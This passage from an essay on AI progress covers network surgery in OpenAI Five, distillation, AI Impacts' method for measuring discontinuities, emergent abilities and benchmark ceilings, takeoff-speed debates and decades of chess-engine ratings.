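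The project later found a way to start a run with less computation. Its April 2022 run, T80, began with a network that a contributor had trained for about two million steps on games from the previous run, T79, according to Leela Chess Zero's documentation. Because the new network learned from T79's games instead of starting from its weights, it could have a different design and still skip the stage of random play.

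A network can learn from a weaker network's games without being limited to its level. AlphaZero's search usually chooses better moves than the network would by itself, and the game records contain the search's choices. A new network that imitates them is therefore imitating a stronger player than the old network. Leela Chess Zero reports that people in the community who retrain networks on the official games usually get stronger ones.

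Developers can also keep the weights when they enlarge a network. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who leads Leela Zero, a similar project for Go, wrote in the forum thread *MCTS beginner questions* that his project had retrained larger networks on all its data and had also used Net2Net, which builds a larger network that starts with the smaller one's behaviour. OpenAI used this idea extensively.

### OpenAI Five: surgery on a running model

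Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players fight to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained a program, OpenAI Five, to play it. A match lasts about 45 minutes, in which the program acts roughly 20,000 times and sees only part of the map. It learned by playing against itself in a single run from June 2018 to April 2019. On 13 April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 online games against the public over four days, although that total includes many games its opponents abandoned. OpenAI also restricted the game, for example by allowing only 17 of its 117 characters.

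The engineers kept changing the design as they went, adding inputs to the network and actions for it to take, while the game's publisher, Valve, released new versions with different rules. Developers usually respond to such changes by training a new network from scratch, but at this scale that would have taken months each time. The engineers instead modified the trained network and continued training it, a procedure they called surgery. They did this successfully more than twenty times in ten months, and also had to undo many failed attempts.

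Surgery aims to change the network's structure without changing its behaviour. If o is anything the network can observe, the condition in the simplest case is

new network(o) = old network(o), for every o

where each side is a set of probabilities for the possible actions. The weights may differ in number and arrangement, as long as the outputs are the same.

Suppose two units in one layer have outputs 3 and 5, and a unit in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 1 and adds the results, which gives 11. An engineer adds a third unit to the first layer, with random incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero. Even if the new unit's output is 7, the next layer computes 2×3 + 1×5 + 0×7, which is still 11. When training resumes, the outgoing weight will change from zero if the new unit is useful.

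The new units need both random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. Random outgoing weights would feed noise into the rest of the network, making it play badly, and the resulting large corrections would destroy what it had learned. The incoming weights must be random because if they were all zero, the new units would be identical, receive identical corrections and never learn to do different things.

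Developers can add new inputs in the same way. The engineers gave the network three timers showing when certain creatures and items would appear, and connected them with weights of zero, so the timers had no effect at first. The network gradually learned to use them.

Other changes could not meet the condition exactly. In August 2018 the engineers doubled the size of the network's memory layer, an LSTM, and the parameter count rose from 44 million to 157 million. This layer feeds its output back into itself, so the engineers could not separate the new units from the old ones as in the example above. They gave the new weights small random values, making them as large as possible without noticeably reducing the network's strength.

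The engineers had to introduce a new action gradually. Players of Dota 2 can pay to revive a dead character immediately, and a fixed script first decided when to do this. When the engineers handed the decision to the network all at once, it made worse decisions than the script had. It then adapted its whole strategy to games in which every player misused the option, and its overall skill dropped. The engineers went back and introduced the action in a small share of the training games, then slowly raised that share to 100%. If the network's rating fell, they reversed the change and tried again more slowly.

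Surgery could add parts but not easily remove them, so the network kept receiving some obsolete inputs, which the engineers held at constant values.

### Rerun and its misleading price

After the match against OG, the engineers wanted to know how well a network trained from scratch would do. In May 2019 they started one, called Rerun, with the final version of the game, the final network design and a simplified schedule of training settings. Two months later it was winning more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, an Elo lead of about 680 points. The engineers stopped training then, although Rerun was still improving.

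Berner and colleagues report that the patched model, OpenAI Five, had levelled off at a lower skill than the fresh one, Rerun, reached. The experiment does not show why. OpenAI Five may have been stuck with habits from the months it had spent learning versions of the game that no longer existed, for part of that time with a much smaller network. Too high a learning rate, as in KataGo's plateau, is a less likely explanation, because the engineers had already cut OpenAI Five's rate below the lowest that Rerun used. But this is one pair of runs, and their settings differed in other ways too.

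OpenAI Five used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute before the match, where one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. Rerun used about 150. It seems OpenAI could have trained a better model with about a fifth of the compute by avoiding surgery.

OpenAI could not have started with Rerun in June 2018, because nobody yet knew how to set it up. Its engineers experimented on OpenAI Five and learned which inputs to include, how to introduce new actions and when to change the learning rate. They used those lessons to plan changes to only four settings in Rerun. The compute figure of 150 covers training a model whose design already exists, while the 770 includes much of the compute used to arrive at that design. A developer who began without this knowledge and followed OpenAI's path would need both, or about 920 in all.

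Twenty restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months, against the ten months that OpenAI Five took. That comparison is unfair to fresh training because, as Berner and colleagues acknowledge, a team that had to restart every time would have made fewer changes and saved them up, like the developers of Leela Chess Zero. Both totals also omit the cost of the machines that played the games. They count only the chips that updated the weights, which made up roughly 30% of the spending on the run.

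It makes sense to patch a model while its design is still changing and to train a fresh one once the design has settled. Patching, or surgery, lets engineers test ideas that only matter at a high level of play, which they couldn't do with a beginner. They moved OpenAI Five to a new version of the game eight days before the match against OG, too late to train a fresh network. Once the changes stop, a final fresh run takes relatively little extra compute (here about a fifth of what OpenAI had already used) and may avoid whatever was limiting the old model.

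### Distillation

A developer can also pass on what a model has learned without passing on its weights. In distillation, the developer trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an old one, the teacher. If the teacher gives one chess move a probability of 60%, another 30% and the rest 10% between them, the student learns to give the same probabilities. These contain more information than a record of the move someone played, because they also show how the teacher rated the other moves.

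In distillation, the teacher and student networks can have different shapes, so developers can make changes that surgery rules out, such as removing part of a network. Berner and colleagues name distillation as an alternative to surgery, along with imitation learning, in which a new network copies the old one's actions. OpenAI used a form of imitation for this purpose when it trained a robot hand to handle a Rubik's Cube. Training the student to the teacher's level takes compute, whereas surgery preserves that level from the start, and the student may copy the teacher's mistakes. To surpass the teacher, the student generally needs something more, such as further training of its own or, in board games, a search that improves on the teacher's choices.

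Distillation more often goes from a large model to a small one, to get a model that is cheaper to use. Training KataGo's old networks on their successors' games had a similar effect. The 10-block network was rated −280 when it stopped playing training games, and extended training raised it to 300. The 15-block network rose from 512 to 935. In the previous run, the 15-block network had reached 327 and the 20-block network 908, so each small network, given better games to learn from, roughly matched the next larger size from the year before. Other improvements between the two runs explain some of the difference, but much of what looks like a limit on a small network can come from its training data.

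### Smooth curves and steps

If developers make a successor match its predecessor before it takes over, performance changes little at the handover, and the benefit appears later as faster improvement. KataGo's switching rule and OpenAI's surgery both work this way. When Leela Zero moved to a 20-block network, a contributor to the forum's *Leela Zero progress thread* noted that it was no stronger at first but then improved further.

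Even a completely different design may bring no jump in strength. Leela Chess Zero's networks used convolutions, which pass information between neighbouring squares, so a signal needs seven steps to cross the board. Its developers replaced them with transformers, which can connect any two squares directly. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) gives each generation's strength when it plays its first choice without searching ahead. The first transformer, BT1, released in August 2022, was only 13 Elo points stronger than the best convolutional network. Its successors led that network by 123, 179 and, in February 2024, 270 points. These gains came from features designed for chess, such as letting the network adjust the links between distant squares to suit the position, and, in the last generation, from doubling the model's size.

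BT1 matched the older network with less than half the parameters and less than half the arithmetic per position, so a chart of efficiency would show a clear step. The same handover can therefore be smooth on one measure and abrupt on another.

Released models show a sudden jump in strength when a developer keeps training a successor privately after it has overtaken the old model. If OpenAI had released OpenAI Five and later Rerun, with nothing in between, the strength of its released models would have jumped by about 680 Elo. During training, Rerun rose through all the levels in between over two months. If OpenAI had released Rerun on the day it matched OpenAI Five, there would have been no jump between the releases.

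A sudden jump in strength can also come from a problem with the old model. In one of Wu's two-day test runs, KataGo became much stronger as soon as a larger network replaced the smaller one. Wu suspects that the smaller network had memorised too much of its limited early data. If so, some of the jump was improvement that the smaller network should already have made.

A bend in a progress curve can come from how the model is rated. OpenAI Five's rating began to rise faster after about 600 petaflop/s-days of training, around the time of a major new version of the game. Berner and colleagues had rated all the earlier snapshots under the final rules, which put snapshots trained on older rules at a disadvantage, and they think this contributed to the bend.

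Practical matters may also affect the date of a step. KataGo's developers released transformer networks on 29 July 2026 and described them as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier models. They began using these networks for self-play only in late August, after more work on the software and after giving volunteers time to upgrade. Commercial developers mostly publish finished models, without the training snapshots that these projects share, so their release curves should show steps even when the models improved smoothly during training. The size of these steps depends partly on how long each developer waits before releasing a model.

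## How to tell a jump from a trend

Whether a new system counts as a jump depends on what people could have expected from the systems before it. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes a simple way to quantify how surprising a new system is. AI Impacts devised the method to study the history of technology, and calls a departure from the earlier trend a discontinuity.

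### Years ahead of schedule

The researcher chooses a metric, collects the best value anyone had reached by each date, and decides what the trend was before the result in question. Then

discontinuity in years = (gain since the last record ÷ earlier gain per year) − years since the last record

Suppose the best chess program was rated 2600 in year 0 and 2800 in year 4, a gain of 50 points a year, and a new program reaches 3100 in year 6. The last 300 points took two years but would have taken six at the earlier rate, so the discontinuity is four years. On a graph, the trend line reaches 2900 in year 6, and the new program is 200 points above it, which is also four years of progress at 50 points a year.

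AI Impacts only reports discontinuities of ten years or more, and calls them large from a hundred years up, so it would leave out this four-year jump, even though four years is a long time in AI. The method also leaves a lot to judgment, because the researcher chooses two points and takes the average rate between them as the earlier rate, rather than fitting a line to all the data. If the researcher had gone back to a slower period and found a rate of 25 points a year, the same program would be 300/25 − 2 = 10 years ahead, enough to be reported.

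The assumed shape of the trend can matter even more. Suppose a metric is 100, 200, 400 and then 1,600 in successive years. If the trend is a straight line, the earlier rate is 150 a year, so the final gain of 1,200 represents eight years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of seven years. If the trend is a doubling every year, the final gain is two doublings in one year, a discontinuity of one year. AI Impacts assumes a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly follow something else, and leans towards the exponential in doubtful cases. Because so much depends on these choices, a researcher also judges whether each result clearly broke with a well-established trend, and AI Impacts calls the discontinuity robust if it did.

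### Overlapping S-curves

A single design usually improves along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. What the frontier looks like depends on when developers start on the next design. These are invented scores for three designs:

| Years since work began | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 3 | 10 | 20 | 29 | 33 | 34 | 34 |
| Design B | 2 | 8 | 24 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 56 |
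| Design C | 3 | 14 | 38 | 60 | 71 | 75 | 76 |

If work on A begins in year 0, on B in year 1 and on C in year 3, then B overtakes A in year 4 and C overtakes B in year 6. The best score available in each year from 0 to 7 is

3, 10, 20, 29, 40, 50, 60, 71

This is close to a straight line of ten points a year, although none of the designs improved at a steady rate. Now suppose that work on B begins only in year 4 and on C in year 9. The best scores from year 0 to year 13 are

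3, 10, 20, 29, 33, 34, 34, 40, 50, 55, 56, 56, 60, 71

The frontier now rises in steps. C is exactly the same design in both cases, but here an observer could easily conclude in year 6 or year 11 that the field had stalled, and in year 13 that C was a breakthrough. Progress is smooth only if developers start on a successor while the current design is still improving, as KataGo's developer did.

If C also stays private until year 13, the public record goes straight from 56 to 71. AI Impacts' method does not count this as a discontinuity. The frontier had risen 53 points in the ten years to the last record, or 5.3 a year, so the 15-point jump equals 2.8 years of progress, slightly less than the three years that had passed. AI Impacts intends this result. If a metric stays flat for a century and then makes up all the missing progress at once, the formula gives a discontinuity of zero. That is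 reasonable for measuring long-run pace, but people dealing with the new system still face a sudden change.

### Ten jumps in 37 trends

AI Impacts applied the method to 37 technological trends and found ten events that each produced a robust discontinuity of more than a century (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The sizes below come from the project's main page, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015), where the count is 38 trends.

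| Event | Metric | Years of progress at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | Highest altitude reached by an object | 227 |
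| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

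Five more events produced robust discontinuities of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best guess, but the earlier records were too noisy or sparse for that to be remarkable. The survey included chess ratings and errors in an image-recognition contest, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years.

About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity, but this doesn't estimate how often technologies jump in general, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It collected about ninety suggestions from social media, acquaintances and a public bounty, and searched the web for images of abrupt-looking graphs. It then favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and had data available. Grace therefore treats the figure as, at best, an upper limit. The researchers did exclude metrics that someone could only have constructed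 to contain a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one street after a household there discovered the cheapest shop.

The *Great Eastern* shows that even a robust result can depend heavily on the assumed growth curve. The figure of 400 years assumes that ship sizes were growing exponentially. Grace notes that the sizes of Royal Navy ships, used because there is no record for ships in general, grew in a way closer to hyperbolic. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

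### Thresholds and sudden spending

Four of the ten events set records for crossing the Atlantic. This happened because aeroplanes got steadily faster from 1903 onwards but couldn't make the crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had that range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. By 1919, when an aeroplane made the crossing, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Gradual improvements in speed and range had produced an abrupt jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings. Anyone plotting both trends could have anticipated the jump, which is a good reason to track AI systems on the abilities that a dangerous or valuable task requires as well as on the task itself.

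Other jumps happened because someone suddenly spent more or wanted something unusual. The *Great Eastern* was roughly five times as heavy as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea, and it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun threw shells 25 miles into the air, against a previous record of about one mile, because the German army in the First World War wanted to frighten Parisians and accepted poor accuracy. Perhaps engineers could have built one much earlier. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. But spending was only part of the cause, since nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material to work.

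A surge in spending can also be measured in years. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so a project that used ten times as much as its rivals would be 1.4 years ahead of the trend (log 10 / log 5), and one that used a hundred times as much would be 2.9 years ahead. Leading developers now spend billions of dollars, so an unexpected hundredfold jump is hard to imagine, and even that would fall well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

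Performance can jump without a jump in value for money. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of arguments about artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), gives the example of guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. When they succeed, bullet speed jumps, but the better guns also have a much higher price. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, because they were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same effect. The argument is weaker when nobody notices the threshold beforehand, because then nobody spends extra to reach it.

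Progress also tended to be faster after a jump. Grace found sharp changes in the growth rate in fifteen trends, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, anyone who assumes that a trend will return to its old pace after a jump, as in the invented "abrupt" line at the start of this history, will often underestimate later progress.

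### Pass-or-fail tests and "emergent" abilities

The choice of test can produce a jump where the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose successive models get each digit of a ten-digit answer right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 99% of the time, and that errors are independent. A test that only accepts a perfect answer gives them p^10:

| Accuracy per digit | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
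| Perfect answers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 90% |

The bottom row looks like a skill that was absent for several generations and then suddenly appeared.

Researchers disagree about whether sudden jumps in language models' abilities are real or a result of how the tests are scored. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, described many abilities as emergent, meaning that they were absent in small models, present in larger ones, and could not be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied in 2023 that most of the sharp rises came from all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

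That explanation covers many cases but probably not all of them. Du and colleagues still found their threshold in pretraining loss when they used continuous scores. The jump from 35% to 90% is also real for anyone who relies on the answers, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. But it doesn't show that the model began to learn in a new way, and a developer who had recorded per-digit accuracy could have forecast it.

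Graphs of emergent abilities usually plot scores against model size or training compute rather than time, so a jump on the graph alone does not show that a skill appeared suddenly. For example, a skill may appear between two neighboring points on the graph, where the second model was trained with ten times the compute of the first. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it takes about 1.4 years to grow that much.

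### The MMLU test and the missing headroom

A test on which models already score near the maximum has the opposite effect. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers 57 subjects, from law to astronomy. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) points out that the annual gain on MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025, while annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. El Louadi concludes that returns on research effort are diminishing, and that this counts against the idea of AI improving itself at an accelerating rate.

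MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, which limits how many points later models can gain. In 2021, DeepMind's Gopher scored 60%, about 16 points above GPT-3's 43.9%, which eliminated 29% of the remaining errors. By 2024 the leading models were scoring around 90%, so another 16-point gain was impossible. A model that goes from 88% to 91.6% gains just 3.6 points but eliminates 30% of the remaining errors, about the same share as in 2021. Some of MMLU's questions also have faulty answer keys, so the practical maximum is below 100%.

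Steady improvement would produce the same pattern, just as a game program's expected score levels off while its Elo rating rises in a straight line. Epoch AI's index, which adds harder tests as models approach the maximum score on the old ones, rose faster later in the same period.

El Louadi's other main graph, which shows loss falling smoothly from 2012 to 2025, cannot show whether progress suddenly accelerated, because its "observed" line is calculated from the growth in training compute and the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. The formula is smooth, so the line would be smooth even if real models had improved in a jump. El Louadi's argument that developers got much of their progress from more compute is better supported, since the scaling laws imply it. Testing whether each dollar buys less progress than it used to would require a benchmark on which the best models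 still score far below the maximum, and spending figures for the tested models rather than for a whole industry.

### No natural unit

A deeper problem with all such measurements is that a point on an AI test may not represent the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of heating from 10 to 11 as from 90 to 91. A higher score is therefore good evidence that one model is better than another, but poor evidence of how much better. Without knowing how much better each model is, words like "steady" and "accelerating" have no fixed meaning.

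METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If ability is proportional to minutes, that one upgrade was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings, or about nine months of progress at the historical pace. Most people would find the logarithmic description more sensible, but the data are consistent with both.

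More elaborate scales, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, have the same problem. The index depends on an S-shaped formula, and a slightly different formula might fit the same test scores about as well but space the models differently. Test designers also write new questions to separate the models current at the time, so the mix of skills the index measures changes over time.

Expressing a jump in years solves part of the problem, because the number of years stays the same if every score is doubled or raised by 100. It does change if one end of the scale is stretched more than the other, as in the example where the same result was either one or seven years early. A claimed jump is therefore more convincing if it appears on both an ordinary and a logarithmic scale, and also on tests that different people designed for different skills. Few claims about individual AI models have passed such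 a check.

### The model from six months earlier

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Paul Christiano argued that the abruptness of AI progress depends on how much better a finished system is than the one its developers could have trained six months earlier. He considered a single system's learning curve almost irrelevant, though people sometimes infer from it that progress will be abrupt. They reason that because a game-playing program can go from random moves to superhuman play in days, a general AI might go from useless to overwhelming just as quickly.

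KataGo gained about 2,050 Elo points between hour 18 and the end of its 19-day training run. But ELF OpenGo was already available by then, and KataGo's narrow win over it corresponds to a lead of only about 70 points, so people looking for a strong Go program saw an improvement of about that size.

Christiano also makes an economic argument. If somebody can raise the money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform the world, because it would have earned profits in the meantime. Investors would therefore fund the intermediate steps. AI Impacts reasons similarly about the worry that a developer could run a huge number of copies of a new AI at once. Any software can be copied cheaply, but this rarely causes a jump because the new copies replace many copies of something slightly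 worse.

In a written exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse system will nearly always have come first, but denied that its effects must have been only slightly smaller. He compared AI that improves itself to a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations, while at 1.001 times it grows about 22,000-fold. The two reactors are almost identical in design and might have been built an hour apart. Yudkowsky also pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains are built much like human brains but who have had far less than a tenth of humanity's impact, and to AlphaGo, which contained little new technology but, in his view, still broke the trend in Go.

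Christiano explained the jump in Go by arguing that progress is easier where people have spent little, and that computer Go had gone from individual programmers to a large team at DeepMind. He expected Go ratings to look fairly smooth if plotted against research spending, though he admitted that he had not looked at the details. He also argued that by the time AI can transform the economy, it will be an industry with trillions of dollars of investment, and no newcomer will be able to leap ahead simply by taking the problem seriously. On the comparison with evolution, he had argued in his essay that natural selection did not select for the ability to do science or build rockets, whereas AI developers try to make each system as useful as possible.

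Spending can explain why easy improvements don't go unused, but that isn't quite enough to make progress smooth. *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a Box in a Basement* notes that a believer in smooth progress may say of any one ingredient that it is easy to add and so won't limit the pace. They can't say this of every ingredient, because smooth progress requires some bottleneck that is slow to remove, and they ought to be able to name it. For today's language models, compute is a plausible candidate because it is expensive and takes years to build up. If someone discovered a method that needed little compute, Christiano's argument would be much weaker.

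Someone who watched the reactor's multiplication factor rise through 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 would know what was coming, even though they would see very little in the power output until the factor passed one. Likewise, comparing an AI model with the one from six months ago is reassuring only if the comparison includes how much each model contributes to building the next.

### Continuity as a planning assumption

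Google DeepMind bases its safety plans partly on the assumption that large jumps are unlikely. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this assumption approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large discontinuous jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort increase fairly gradually. They argue that if developers went in one step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. Shah and colleagues judge that AI progress doesn't look that discontinuous, so developers can test safety methods on each generation and correct mistakes before the next. Developers can also prepare for the abilities that might appear over the next few increases in scale and leave more remote ones for later.

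The experiments with Hex fit the assumption of continuous progress well, since playing strength rose smoothly with compute. But those were small networks playing one game, and general capability is an average over many skills. The average can rise smoothly while a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, goes from unreliable to reliable within one generation. Developers who rely on continuity still need separate tests for the few skills that could do serious harm.

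The assumption concerns progress per unit of input, and Shah and colleagues explicitly set no limit on progress per year. They consider it plausible that AI will automate research and so speed up its own development. Capability could then rise smoothly with compute and research effort while those inputs grew so fast that a year's worth of progress took a month. AI Impacts' method would record a discontinuity of eleven months, too small to report. A developer that tested its models every three months would miss most of the intermediate systems. It therefore makes more sense to schedule tests by how much compute and research has gone into a model since the last test.

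## Chess: decades of small steps

Chess has one of the longest records for testing whether progress is continuous. From 1984 to 2023 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, or SSDF, played chess programs against one another on standard home computers and published their Elo ratings. In that time developers replaced the computers, the programs, the way programs judge a position and finally the way they learn. The best year-end rating rose from 1631 to 3586, at a fairly even pace until the last few years:

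| Period | Best rating at start and end | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 to 1997 | 1631 to 2418 | 61 |
| 1997 to 2007 | 2418 to 2935 | 52 |
| 2007 to 2018 | 2935 to 3502 | 52 |
| 2018 to 2023 | 3502 to 3586 | 17 |

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that between 1984 and 2018, this list had no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress.

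### Deep Blue and the home computers

The SSDF list omits IBM's Deep Blue, the most famous chess computer, because SSDF tested programs on standard hardware. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in May 1997. Like other strong chess programs of the next twenty years, it combined an evaluation function with a search method called alpha-beta. The evaluation function scored each position by adding up features that experts had chosen, such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. Alpha-beta looked many moves ahead and skipped lines of play that couldn't affect the choice of move.

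Deep Blue was a supercomputer, whereas the best program on the Swedish list that year, HIARCS 6.0, ran on a 200 MHz Pentium PC. HIARCS was rated 2418 and Kasparov about 2800, a level no program on the list reached until 2004. IBM's spending therefore put Deep Blue roughly seven years ahead of programs on home computers. The two rating scales aren't strictly comparable, although SSDF calibrated its ratings against human players in 2000.

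Ratings of the best chess computers of any kind also rose fairly steadily. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites a 1994 estimate by L. Stephen Coles that the best computer rating had risen by about 40 points a year since 1960. The pace on the Swedish list changed little after machines passed the world champion.

### Rybka 3 and the new test computer

From 2001 to 2007 the leading programs on the list all ran on the same type of computer, with a 1200 MHz Athlon processor. Better software alone raised the top rating by 226 points, or 38 a year. The largest step came in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 finished the year 94 points above the previous leader, Shredder 9.

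At the end of 2008, Deep Rybka 3 led the SSDF list with a rating of 3238, 303 points above the leader a year earlier. But SSDF had introduced a new test computer at the same time, with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores, and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. Grace separated the effect of the new computer from that of the new program. The average program on the list gained 120 points from the change of computer. Two other rating lists, which had kept their hardware, also showed large jumps when Rybka 3 appeared, and SSDF's jump was bigger than theirs by roughly the same 120 points. That leaves about 180 points for the new program.

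Between 1984 and 2007 the top rating rose by 57 points a year, so a gain of 303 points equaled 5.3 years of progress. One year had passed since the previous record, so the discontinuity was 4.3 years. If only the 180 points from software count, the discontinuity is about two years.

AI Impacts' review of arguments about artificial general intelligence describes the same jump, but dates it to 2007 and puts its size at "a bit over five years". The figure is 5.3 years instead of 4.3 because the review counts the years of earlier progress needed for the same gain, without subtracting the time that has passed. The date probably refers to the last point before the rise, at the end of 2007. SSDF published the list with Rybka 3 on top in September 2008.

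After the jump, the top rating barely moved for five years, ending 2013 at 3241. Grace, writing that year, saw decades of steady progress, one large jump and then no further progress. But the rating rose by an average of 51 points a year from 2007 to 2013, including the jump and the standstill, and by 52 points a year over the next five years. A forecaster who had ignored the jump and the standstill and extended the old trend would have made a good forecast.

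### Hardware and software

Faster hardware brings diminishing returns for any one program. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other, with one looking a level deeper than the other. An extra level, which takes roughly six times the speed, added about 200 rating points between 1400 and 2000, and less above that. A test of Houdini 3, a leading program in 2013, showed the same pattern over a much wider range. Examining 4,000 positions per move instead of 2,000 added 303 points, while examining 4 million instead of 2 million added only 79.

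A better program plays better at every level of computing power. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) took Stockfish 8, an open-source program from 2016 rated about 3400, and estimated its strength on slower machines. On a 1997 home computer, it would have reached about 3000. The best home program of 1997 was rated 2418, so about 580 of the roughly 980 points gained in two decades came from software and 400 from hardware. By the same estimates, Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov on a PC available in 1994, three years before IBM did so with a supercomputer.

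The split is rough, because another program would have lost a different number of points on the slow machine. But it agrees with the Swedish SSDF list, where software alone added 38 points a year from 2001 to 2007, compared with a long-run total of 57 a year from hardware and software together. Both kinds of progress came in jumps, since SSDF changed its computers only every few years and a new program could take the lead by a wide margin. The hardware and software jumps mostly came in different years, but in 2008 they coincided.

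### AlphaZero: nine hours of training

AlphaZero replaced every part of the standard design at once. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) explains how DeepMind adapted it from its Go program, AlphaGo Zero. A neural network that learned from self-play replaced the handcrafted evaluation, the more selective Monte Carlo tree search replaced alpha-beta, and specialised AI chips replaced ordinary processors. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

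AlphaZero began with random moves and overtook Stockfish 8 after four hours of training. It needed so few hours partly because DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate the training games. The full run took about nine hours, which would be about five years on one such chip. Progress also slowed during the run. In the five hours after it passed Stockfish, AlphaZero built up a lead of perhaps 100 Elo points, compared with the thousands of points it had gained in the first four hours.

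In the match that followed, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. That is a score of 64%, and the Elo formula turns it into a lead of 100 points. Chess players objected to the conditions almost immediately. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post about the match, lists the main complaints:

- Stockfish had a fixed minute for each move, so it couldn't save time on obvious moves and spend it on critical ones.
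- It played without its library of prepared openings and its tables of perfect endgame play.
- Its 64 parallel threads shared only one gigabyte of memory for storing evaluations.

Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest" in the Chess.com report *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*. He thought fairer conditions would have changed the margin but not the winner.

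DeepMind's second match supported his view. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave each program three hours plus 15 seconds a move, and ran Stockfish on the hardware it used in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a leading tournament for chess programs. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6, a lead of 52 Elo points. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening library. The lead was about half that of the first match, but unfair conditions in the first match may not explain all of the difference, since programs also draw more often when they have more time per move.

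Stockfish 8 was about thirteen months old when DeepMind announced AlphaZero. At the trend of 50 points a year, a new program would have been about 54 points stronger than Stockfish 8 by then. AlphaZero was about a year ahead of that trend based on the first match, and almost exactly on it based on the second. This probably understates its lead, because it also beat the January 2018 version of Stockfish, and because of the draws.

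Public programs caught up with AlphaZero quickly. Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, released in January 2020, was 150 points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero and 50 points stronger than version 10. By that estimate, version 10 had matched AlphaZero's 100-point margin by November 2018, within a year of the first match. The comparison is indirect, because DeepMind never released AlphaZero and version 10 never played it. Leela Chess Zero, which uses AlphaZero's method, won the TCEC title in 2019, and Stockfish won it back that October.

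### How draws compress the scale

Frequent draws pull both players' scores towards 50%. If a fraction *d* of the games end in draws, even a player who wins all the others scores only 1 − *d*/2. The largest Elo lead that a match can show is then

largest lead = 400 · log10((2 − d) / d)

| Share of draws | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|
| 50% | 191 |
| 72% | 100 |
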